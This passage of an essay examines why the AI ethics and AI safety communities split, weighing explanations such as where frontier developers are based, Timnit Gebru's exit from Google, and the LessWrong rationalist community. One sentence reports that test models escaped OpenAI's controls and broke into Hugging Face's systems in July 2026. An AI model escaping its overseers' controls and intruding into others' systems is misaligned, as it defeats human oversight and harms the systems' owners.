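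The order came up again when experts drafted a code of practice to spell out these duties. The version of July 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It leaves discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights as matters to consider when developers look for further risks. European civil-society groups had objected to this ranking in earlier drafts. This dispute did divide along the two camps' agendas. It looks like a home-grown ethics camp objecting to a partly imported agenda, since the groups had their own basis in European rights law, while much of the list of four came from a debate that American and British safety researchers had led.

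Roytburg and Miller suggest that such cases arise because each camp gives policymakers an incomplete view. They argue that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics leaves out long-term catastrophe. They overstate the neglect of bias, since the International AI Safety Report of 2025 has sections on both bias and privacy. But such documents do circulate between countries, and institutions copy each other's forms. A country can therefore adopt the safety camp's institutions without taking up its dispute with the ethics camp. China's AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

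The table grades each country on the three parts of the split. "Unknown" means that the evidence doesn't support a judgement, not that the part is absent.

| Country | Separate agendas | Separate networks | Open hostility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain (for comparison) | Yes, with shared topics | Two clusters with a large overlap | Yes, sharper since 2023 | Moderate |
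| China | Partly joined in official documents and in the ethics literature | Contact among leading figures; otherwise unknown | None visible, but the state limits dispute | Moderate on agendas, low on the rest |
| France | Both present; some people combine them | Some links; extent unknown | Unknown among researchers | Low |
| Germany | Ethics agenda well established; safety agenda probably smaller | Unknown | Mild, in criticism of industry's talk of risk | Low |
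| Canada | Both present; Bengio has worked on both | Some links; extent unknown | Unknown | Low |
| India | Official safety work includes bias and privacy | Unknown | Unknown | Low |
| Japan | Official definition of safety includes fairness and privacy | Unknown | Unknown | Low |
| Brazil and Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No grade |

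## Where the frontier developers are

The United States and Britain, where the split is clearest, are also home to most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The location explanation holds that this caused the split. When such a company opens an office, it hires people to keep its models under control, so researchers who worry about losing control move to the same city. Non-profits and training programmes open nearby because their members want those jobs or hope to influence the people who hold them. Researchers who study how algorithms treat tenants or benefit claimants have less reason to come. They can often do their work without access to an unreleased model, and their results may embarrass the company. If it does hire them, they may not stay long. Within a few years, the safety camp has friends inside the developers, while the ethics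 camp criticises them from elsewhere. Politicians who ask the companies about the dangers of AI then hear the safety camp's priorities first.

Some of this is easy to document. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites a Stanford finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Researchers have followed the computers and the salaries. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, writes that 71% of new AI PhDs go into industry and 20% into universities, where the two shares were roughly equal in 2011. (Justen works at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, and says so.)

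Politicians listen to insiders. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed a letter from AI company staff a week after its release and cited "serious warnings from the people building them". Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, called the Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI a "closed door industry-dominated process". But the ethics camp has had some access. Kak held one of three civil-society seats at the British AI safety summit in 2023, according to the AI Now Institute.

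### Developers and their safety staff

Developers do not appear to publish how many safety researchers they employ in each city, so a map of them is partly guesswork. The staff letter that Gottheimer endorsed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), helps somewhat by showing which companies employ people willing to sign a public warning. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on 28 July 2026, the day the letter came out, and counted 1,134 signatures by employer in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). Two days later, the signatories included staff of xAI and Mistral, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026).

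| Developer | Headquarters | Main safety staff | Signatures on 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | San Francisco | 533 |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | San Francisco | 330 |
| Google DeepMind | London; parent company in Mountain View, California | London, with a group near San Francisco | 191 for all of Google |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Probably near San Francisco | 62 |
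| xAI | Palo Alto, California | Unknown | Few, if any |
| Mistral AI | Paris | Unknown | Few, if any |
| Moonshot AI, Zhipu | Beijing | Unknown | None reported |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Hangzhou | Unknown | None reported |

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta account for 1,116 of the 1,134 signatures. At least two of the other 18 came from Inherent, a young company based in London, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Organised concern among developers' staff is thus largely Californian, with a smaller presence in London. However, the letter is American and addressed to the American government, so it would attract few signatures in Hangzhou in any case.

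The count also shows a limit of the location explanation. Meta, in Menlo Park, is less than an hour's drive from Anthropic, in San Francisco, and has far more employees, yet Anthropic supplied more than eight times as many signatures. Signing was easier at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. But two companies in the same region can evidently attract very different people, so something other than the region must affect who joins each one.

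### San Francisco and New York

In the autumn of 2026, a couple of dozen people met for a picnic in San Francisco to discuss how to slow AI down. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the organiser chose the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The guests came from start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist groups. One had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, and another thought better cybersecurity would help a lot. Someone else had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship at a third of the salary.

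On 19 October, the AI Now Institute and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York. The institute's *Press* page lists the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, the former antitrust chief Lina Khan and the writers Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy among the speakers and guests. Mamdani spoke about the expansion of data centres and holding AI companies to account.

The two events fit a wider pattern. Many of the best-known American safety organisations are in or around San Francisco, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, METR and Redwood Research in Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. AI Now and Data & Society, which studies the social effects of data and automation, are in New York. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased facial recognition, grew out of work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,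 and DAIR has staff in several countries.

People who live 2,500 miles apart don't meet by chance, so distance probably helps keep the networks separate. But these locations fit the funding explanation just as well. Open Philanthropy had its offices in San Francisco, and the Ford Foundation has its offices in New York, where many national newspapers and magazines are also based. If AI Now had opened in Oakland with the same donors and press contacts, it might be no closer to the safety camp than it is now.

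The pattern also has exceptions. The University of California, Berkeley, has housed both Stuart Russell's centre for making AI compatible with human interests and Deborah Raji, a prominent researcher on auditing algorithms for discrimination. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has fought surveillance for decades, is in San Francisco. In New York, danah boyd founded Data & Society while working for Microsoft's research division, and AI Now's founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, worked at Microsoft and Google. Justen likewise traces the ethics camp partly to research on fairness inside AI companies. Some critics of present harms therefore started inside the technology industry and became outsiders later.

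### London, Oxford and Cambridge

Britain offers a slightly better test, because for years its one frontier developer, DeepMind, was in London while its best-known safety institutes were elsewhere. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, five years before DeepMind existed, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. Both cities had philosophers, and Oxford also had the founders of effective altruism.

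London has DeepMind, but it also has the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect people and society and is much closer to the ethics camp. Early on, safety institutes tended to be in the university towns and critics of present harms in London, roughly the opposite of what we would expect if proximity to a developer alone explained where each group was based.

The later pattern fits the location explanation better. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in London in 2023, and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, started there that year. By then London had both DeepMind's staff to recruit from and government ministers, and no one seems to have established which mattered more. Oxford and Cambridge are also only about an hour from London by train. A researcher could live in Cambridge and have most of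 her professional friends at DeepMind, so Britain is a weak test of the explanation.

One of the better-known attempts to reconcile the camps also came from Cambridge. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both worked there, published an article on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Such an article may be easier to write where AI developers don't employ many of one's colleagues, but a single article can't show that.

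### Companies founded by people who were already worried

The order of events is a more serious problem for the location explanation. If developers created the safety camp by hiring, they should have existed before it.

The safety camp came first, though it was small. Justen begins its history around 1995 with an email list called the Extropians, whose members hoped to hasten a technological transformation of human life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, argued in 1998 that reaching this transformation as fast as possible was the purpose of life. By 2001 he was writing about how to make a powerful AI friendly, and he became steadily more worried as he failed to find an answer. The list also included Bostrom and Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind.

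Justen recounts that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party after a conference, and that within weeks Thiel made the first large investment in DeepMind. Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AI may kill everyone, thus helped launch one of the companies he now wants to stop. In 2011, Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century.

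Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI five years later, partly from fear that Hassabis would end up controlling an all-powerful AI. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Anthropic began in a similar way in 2021, when seven senior OpenAI staff who reportedly did not trust the company to take safety seriously left to found it.

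So the concern helped to produce the developers, and the developers then paid for more people to be concerned. The careers of individual researchers run the same way. Victoria Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute before she joined DeepMind, and Evan Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he went to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. None of them learned to fear AI from an employer. For people like these, the workplace is a result of belonging to the safety camp. (How far an online community, LessWrong, had shaped the founders' views is a separate matter.)

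The frontier developers cannot have given the safety camp its original agenda, but their location could still have made the split larger. Several hundred well-paid researchers in one city can form a camp that quarrels with another in the national press, which a few dozen people on an email list could not do. The ethics camp formed in the mid-2010s, when DeepMind already existed and OpenAI was new, so the developers could have affected its relations with the safety camp almost from the beginning.

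### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

The best evidence that the workplace can cause hostility comes from Google. Timnit Gebru joined the company in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In autumn 2020, they were preparing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" for a conference with several colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender. The paper criticised the environmental and social costs of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it.

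Gebru replied by asking who had objected and on what grounds, and said that if the company refused to tell her, she would agree on a leaving date after her holiday. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, criticising Google's diversity efforts and its treatment of her. In early December, a manager told her that Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing her message to the list as conduct unfit for a manager.

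Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the paper omitted recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met her demands, and that the company had respected her decision. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Members of her team added that Google had often approved papers at short notice. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused but did not say that the company had fired her. In February 2021, Google also dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

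Gebru and Google agree that she set conditions and that Google ended her employment at once. They disagree mainly over whether her conditional offer to leave was a resignation. The location explanation doesn't depend on who is right, since on either account a developer parted with its leading internal critic over a paper about its own technology. A year later, Gebru founded DAIR, which published the angry reply to the 2023 pause letter.

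Her opponents in 2020 were Google's managers, however, and no published account gives safety researchers a part in the dispute, so something else must have turned anger at a company into anger at a research field. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun suggests that people on the left who distrusted AI companies also distrusted safety researchers because they saw both as part of "the same Silicon Valley tribe of SF and Berkeley weirdos". This supports the location explanation, because people who share a city, a social circle and often an employer with the developers are easy to mistake for their representatives.

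Gebru also disagreed with the safety camp before she worked at Google. In Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he called AI an existential risk when climate change already was one. He answered that climate change would not kill every human. If her memory is accurate, Google made an existing disagreement bitter.

Safety researchers also fall out with developers. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with an open letter that drew 15 million views, according to L'ADN's *Face à l'IA, les salariés des Big Tech démissionnent*. Neither his departure nor the founding of Anthropic made the safety camp hostile to the ethics camp. A quarrel with an employer seems to turn one camp against the other only when the other appears to side with the employer.

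### Whether talk of extinction serves the companies

Many in the ethics camp believe that the safety camp serves the companies' interests, intentionally or not, for example by helping to sell their products. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that hype makes AI products look powerful while hiding what companies do with them, such as replacing secure careers with piecework. Guillaud (2025) summarizes their argument at length in *IA, la grande escroquerie*. If they are right, warning that a product could end the world also promotes it by making it seem powerful.

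Gebru's version is about control. She told Duran that the billionaires' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if the "good guys" own it and an apocalypse if they don't, and she linked this message to defence contracts and the coming sale of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Sarah Myers West made a third case against the 2023 letter, arguing in remarks published by the AI Now Institute that attention to hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Accelerationists, who otherwise share little with the ethics camp, also accuse large developers of using safety to get rules that would hold back smaller rivals.

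Safety researchers reply that they mean what they say. The best support for this comes from conversations not meant for customers. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", a colleague wrote in a private group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), based on interviews with a dozen employees of four companies, describes similar talk in encrypted chats and at private dinners. People rarely keep up an advertising campaign among themselves. The guest at the picnic also gave up two-thirds of a salary, which people rarely do for advertising.

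Sincerity is a good answer to the charge of cynicism, but not to the argument about the warnings' effects. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, accepts that most of the people who warned of imminent superhuman AI had good intentions. He argues that they still gave developers "essentially free publicity" and helped persuade the American government that it had to have the technology. Private messages showing sincerity can't refute that argument. The effects also don't settle whether the warnings are true. Test models did escape from OpenAI's controls and break into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, regardless of who profits from saying so.

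Gebru's argument about share sales is hard to test because it explains opposite outcomes. She said that the companies had amplified the rhetoric because they were about to sell shares, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to. Comparing companies would be more informative. If talk of extinction sold AI, one would expect Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek to have used it as much as Anthropic, but they have used it far less. Differences between the founders seem to explain this better, although a critic could answer that only one or two firms can profit from a reputation for caution.

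### The staff letter of July 2026

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing that development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that they had. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they went to the government because no company could risk slowing down alone.

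The letter's caution was deliberate, or at least useful. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who would have gone further, praised the drafters for leaving out the full scale of the threat and avoiding words such as "pause" and "shutdown". He thought they had said about as much as they could without losing signatures.

Unusually for staff politics, management largely agreed. Amodei signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea in statements to Gold. Meta declined to comment. Staff became more confrontational in September. Coxon, who had signed in July, resigned, and some employees began to press executives for a pause until the companies had proper safeguards. Others formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

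None of the best-known ethics critics appears to have answered the July letter directly. They responded in the autumn, after Coxon's resignation and an essay in which Amodei called for slower development. In *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*, the journalist Brian Merchant (2026) asked how much of the news was "doom marketing" and why companies that believed their own warnings were still building the technology. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harms worse. But he objected that the industry could not be trusted to restrain itself, and that Amodei's proposed outside monitors would lack the legal penalties that make banking regulators effective. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wanted a citizens' assembly, independent of the developers and national governments,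 to set the pace.

Karpf and Landemore object to who is deciding, whereas DAIR in 2023 mainly objected that the risks were hypothetical. Their complaint about insiders is what the location explanation would lead us to expect, and it is an old one. The Conversationalist's *The Prodigal Techbro* (2020) mocked the technology executive who leaves, repents and immediately becomes a moral authority. In October 2026 Merchant was writing about the "big tech defectors you're not hearing about".

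Some critics still make the earlier objection. According to AI Now's summary, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, still separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and Gebru still says that there are no machine gods. But Sun thinks that much of the American left dropped its distrust of the safety camp during 2026, influenced by Senator Bernie Sanders and the attack on Hugging Face. If so, hostility fell within a few months although no office moved, which suggests that location may help to explain whom the ethics camp distrusts but not why that distrust rises and falls.

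Location explains agendas least of all. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise in May 2026 to oppose the supply of AI for military use. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter against loosening the limits on military AI, after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Surveillance is among the ethics camp's oldest subjects. One of the first names on *Pacing the Frontier* is Laura Weidinger of Google, who is best known for a survey of the harms of language models that begins with discrimination.

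## The online rationalist community

People who feared advanced AI before any company was building it found each other online, and the rationalist community grew out of their email lists. This community, which is partly residential, centers on the website LessWrong and is concerned with reasoning and risks from AI. On this explanation, AI ethics and AI safety split because rationalists developed their own ways of writing, arguing and making friends, which researchers on algorithmic discrimination had no reason to learn. Donors and AI companies then widened the existing split.

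### From the Extropians to Berkeley

The Extropians' list welcomed almost anyone who was hopeful about technology. Around 2001 Yudkowsky started a narrower list, SL4, named after "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale of how strange an idea about the future a person could discuss calmly. Members didn't have to persuade each other that superhuman AI was possible, so they could go straight to discussing what it might do, and sceptics had little reason to join.

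In 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about why people reason badly. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily for about two years, and in 2009 his essays became the core of a new site, LessWrong, where readers could post as well. Most of the essays are about probability, evidence and self-deception, and AI appears in them as a subject on which careless reasoning could be fatal. Readers looking for advice on clear thinking could easily become interested in the argument about AI.

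Yudkowsky's institute settled in Berkeley, the Center for Applied Rationality opened there in 2012 to run workshops, and community members rented houses together nearby. Justen describes LessWrong in the 2010s as the place where people took artificial general intelligence seriously before the mainstream did. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group while he worked at the payments company Stripe. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human preferences, posted prolifically on LessWrong.

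The fear is much older than the rationalist community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. The rationalists added a place where people outside universities could work on the problem together.

### How a forum could divide a field

LessWrong's members share a large vocabulary. A "paperclip maximiser" is an imagined machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because nobody gave it a reason to stop. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that machines with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off. Both terms draw attention to what a powerful machine will pursue, and are little help in describing a hiring program that rejects women because its makers trained it on men's CVs. Someone who learns to think about AI in these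 terms will tend to choose different problems from someone who starts with the hiring program, and so the two agendas separate.

Publishing on forums affects networks more directly. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, the researcher describes people who post papers without peer review and quickly build on each other's work because they think the matter is urgent. Speed helps if time is short. But a writer who publishes only on a forum has no peer reviewer to ask her to cite the research on discrimination, and an ethics researcher who reads journals may never come across her work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed research on safety, left out LessWrong and its more technical offshoot, the Alignment Forum, though it acknowledged them as central platforms for certain communities.

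Forums have not replaced conferences, however. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is sharply critical of the safety camp, describes it as an insular community that developed mainly outside universities. Yet 97.1% of the conference papers on safety that it confirmed were at mainstream venues, and only 63 papers were at three ethics venues. Safety researchers evidently do submit their work to outside reviewers, but mostly to other specialists in machine learning. That would keep them apart from the ethics camp without cutting them off from academia. (The count also leaves out anyone who publishes only on forums, so it understates the insularity of the field as a whole.)

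Recruitment often starts before a first job. A student might join a campus reading group, work through a standard set of books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and then spend part of a summer at a camp for beginners in safety research. She may already have most of her professional friends before she meets an employer or a donor. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, which comes from within the community, warns that people may skim the readings and come to believe the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Such a group would pass on its agenda and a set of friends more reliably than the reasons for the agenda.

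LessWrong's rules also reward a particular way of arguing. Moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, as *From Paperclips to Bombs* explains, and readers vote on posts and comments, with votes counting for more when they come from members who have earned many themselves. Members are expected to admit uncertainty, state probabilities and read an opponent's argument charitably. These habits help people find mistakes in arguments about future machines, but critics of technology often start by asking who profits from a claim and who was absent when it was made. Many rationalists regard such questions as attacks on the speaker that don't address the argument, while many in the ethics camp regard the answers as evidence. As a result, two people can offend each other even when each is following the norms of their own camp.

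*From Paperclips to Bombs* also tested whether discussion of AI risk on LessWrong changed after the release of ChatGPT, using 884 posts from the year before and the year after. A program compared each post with 32 sample sentences about "abstract" risks, such as tiny robots turning all matter into paperclips, and 32 about "tangible" ones, such as tricking ChatGPT into giving harmful advice. Posts moved towards tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and somewhat further after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about both kinds, so the forum had not split into factions.

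The classifier was fairly crude, and people checked only 40 of the posts by hand. Even so, the result weakens the claim that the two agendas differ because rationalists ignore existing systems. Rationalists did discuss existing systems, but mostly as new opportunities for criminals and terrorists. The study had no category for discrimination, so it doesn't show how often members discussed it.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the safety camp's culture

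The fullest academic account of this mechanism is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024). They call the safety camp an "epistemic community", meaning that it has clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine how its members sustain it through online community-building (including forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

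Ahmed and colleagues conclude that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group because she is worried about ethics. She reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in her spare time. No one stops her from studying discrimination, but her friends, reading and career lead her to other topics. Members also spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives a fairly small group lasting influence on public debate.

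In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed and other contributors to the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Ahmed said she had met people in effective altruist clothing who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." The network evidently mattered more to them than the agenda. She had also seen forum users advise each other not to mention that a project was connected to effective altruism. If that was common, it helps to explain the hostility, because critics who discover an undisclosed connection will suspect that there are more.

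The study is a limited test of what caused the split. Ahmed and colleagues examined only the safety camp and say they did not explore parallel communities in depth. The ethics camp also has favourite books, its own conferences and friendships that lead to jobs, and without a comparison nobody can tell whether the safety camp is unusually closed. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Ahmed told Overthink that the team began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived effective altruist donor. Anyone who starts from a list of grants will find a community with money, so the study cannot separate the community's influence from the donors'. Ahmed had also worked at the AI Now Institute, which may have affected what she noticed.

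The special issue is some evidence that the ethics camp, like the safety camp, found mainstream computer science unwelcoming and made its own place to publish. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that several of the papers had struggled to find a publisher, and that earlier reviewers had called such work too negative or too quick to generalise about people. The editors found a journal that would take the papers together, and the contributors helped review each other's work. Rationalists often give a similar reason for posting on the Alignment Forum, saying that ordinary reviewers don't understand what they are trying to do.

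Safety researchers have taken some of the criticism seriously. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts that relying on trust and reputation could produce a monoculture. It proposes a code that would require researchers to document their work and share it publicly, so that outsiders could check the claims of even a close-knit group. Such a code might improve safety research, but it would not in itself give ethics researchers a reason to read it.

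### The TESCREAL dispute

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres see the community's history as a reason to distrust the whole pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, they coined the acronym in 2023 for seven outlooks they consider one bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four look forward to remaking humanity through technology and spreading into space, and the other three offer ways to reason about what to do and whose interests to count.

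In the same issue of *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of that movement remain widespread among people building AGI, who use the language of safety to avoid being held to account. They also make a practical argument, independent of this history, that engineers can write safety procedures for a system with a defined task, such as diagnosing one disease, but nobody knows how to do so for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

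Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the profit motive can explain why Google and Microsoft put billions into AI companies, but not why anyone founded DeepMind or OpenAI when AGI looked like science fiction. Torres argues that to explain that, one has to know what the founders had been reading.

Torres also argues that the public misunderstands the phrase "existential risk". Some longtermist writers count our technologically altered descendants as part of humanity, and count a permanent failure to reach a much greater future as an existential catastrophe. On those definitions, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction, and an existential catastrophe could happen even if *Homo sapiens* survived for ever. This is a fair point about part of the philosophical literature, but most signatories of a letter about extinction mean that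 AI might kill people.

Some evidence supports the charge of eugenics. Bostrom discusses selecting embryos for intelligence in *Superintelligence*. In January 2023 he apologised for and repudiated a 1996 email to the Extropians in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The apology came two months before the pause letter and gave the ethics camp, many of whose members were Black researchers or studied racism, a concrete reason to distrust a founder of the safety camp.

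Replies to Gebru and Torres mostly object to grouping these ideologies together. James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the acronym makes scattered and often quarrelling groups look like something close to a conspiracy. Ozy Brennan made a related complaint in the magazine *Asterisk*. Torres partly concedes the point, and told Hendrix that many people at the AI companies reject these ideologies or don't know how close they are to them. But Torres also said that even the most extreme "doomers" want AGI as soon as possible. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2023 demand to shut down AGI development, unless "as soon as possible" means once it is safe, however long that takes.

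The origin of an idea also doesn't determine whether it is true. A claim that engineers may lose control of a system could come from an unpleasant email list and still be correct, and the practical argument for narrow systems would hold even if the founders of AGI companies had all been egalitarians. As a history, the TESCREAL paper is strongest when it documents who knew whom, and its weakest claims infer people's present attitudes from their past acquaintances.

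The argument also suggests why there is hostility, which separate funding explains poorly. Gebru and Torres mainly attack a community's beliefs and intellectual ancestry, and they treat money as the means by which those beliefs spread. A researcher who accepts their account has a moral reason to avoid the safety camp, whoever funds it.

### Where the rationalists live

The community's own surveys give some idea of its geography. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reported 558 responses, about half of them from the United States. *2022 Survey Results* had only 186 responses. The shares in the table are based only on respondents who named a country.

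| Country | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 95 (51.1%) | 274 (49.6%) |
| Canada | 5 (2.7%) | 39 (7.1%) |
| Germany | 11 (5.9%) | 37 (6.7%) |
| Britain | 20 (10.8%) | 34 (6.2%) |
| Russia | 4 (2.2%) | 20 (3.6%) |
| France | 6 (3.2%) | 17 (3.1%) |

Respondents are volunteers, and their number depends heavily on where the survey is advertised. There were 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023, but the size of the community surely did not change that much. In 2023 Screwtape advertised the survey in one place after another to see how many responses each would bring. The survey and its site are in English, so people who read the essays only in Russian are missing. Britain's apparent fall from second place to fourth could easily reflect who saw an advertisement.

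Surveys of effective altruists, a separate group that overlaps with the rationalists, also have far more respondents from the United States than from any other country. A large American share is consistent with every explanation of the split.

Canada fits the community explanation less well. The 2023 figures show about one respondent per million Canadians and 0.8 per million Americans, so rationalists seem to be at least as common in Canada. Yet there is no good evidence of an equally bitter quarrel there. The sample included only 39 Canadians, so this casts doubt on the explanation but doesn't refute it. Many Canadian rationalists may also take part in the American quarrel online, which would make the quarrel hard to assign to either country.

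Respondents resemble each other in ways that could matter more than nationality. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that their median age was 29, 89.3% were recorded as male at birth and 56.5% worked in computing. Their politics were broadly progressive and libertarian. The ethics camp draws more on law and the social sciences, and its politics lean towards social justice. Politics and education may therefore be confounders, because they could lead one person to LessWrong and another to a conference on fairness, and also make the two dislike each other when they meet. If so, the forum would have brought together people who were already like-minded.

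### Moscow, Prague, Berlin and Tel Aviv

Rationalist communities that use a language other than English, or are far from a frontier developer, ought to help test whether the rationalist community causes the split. If it does, its local branches should keep apart from local critics of AI wherever such critics exist. There seems to be no study of these branches, so what follows rests on scattered facts, and anyone who knows the people involved could prove it wrong.

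Among non-English-speaking countries, Russia comes closest to having its own rationalist community. Volunteers translated Yudkowsky's essays for a Russian LessWrong site, and in 2015 rationalists opened Kocherga, a Moscow venue for workshops and meetings. Readers also paid for a large Russian print run of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, which teaches his approach to reasoning. Russian companies train large models, but none is a frontier developer.

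Something like an ethics camp existed in Moscow too. The digital-rights group Roskomsvoboda and the activist Alena Popova fought the city's use of facial recognition, partly in court. They were mainly activists and lawyers rather than researchers, and their opponents were the police and the city government. There is no known public quarrel between them and the readers of LessWrong. People facing the Russian state would understandably not spend their time on one, and many in both groups have probably left the country since 2022. The two groups may well have had separate agendas and separate friends, but the case provides little evidence about hostility.

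Prague has a stronger claim as a centre of safety research. The Alignment of Complex Systems group, led by Jan Kulveit, works at Charles University, and the city has hosted summer schools and a camp for newcomers to the field. Prague also has groups working on ethical concerns, from which safety researchers could split. The digital-rights organisation Iuridicum Remedium campaigns against surveillance, and the Czech Academy of Sciences has a centre for the ethics of technology and the environment.

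Prague's safety researchers have partly moved towards subjects that ethics researchers would recognise. Kulveit co-wrote a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually replaces them, without any machine seizing power. The shift may reflect a university setting or the interests of one group. The Prague case can't be used to separate the community's influence from that of its donors, because effective altruists have supported much of this activity. It is also a poor test of the influence of language, since the researchers publish in English. The survey had so few Czech respondents in 2022 that the Czech Republic doesn't appear in its list of countries.

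Berlin may be the most promising of the four cities. It hosts a yearly LessWrong Community Weekend, and since 2016 it has been home to AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions and their effects on people. Germany has no frontier developer, so any distance between the two groups can't be due to one of them working for such a company in the same city. German academics, including those in the Shaping AI project, have criticised industry's talk of existential risk, but their target was the technology companies. A study of whether people who attend the weekend know, cite or work with AlgorithmWatch's staff would be cheap and informative. The weekend is in English, though, so even in Berlin the community would not be independent of the language.

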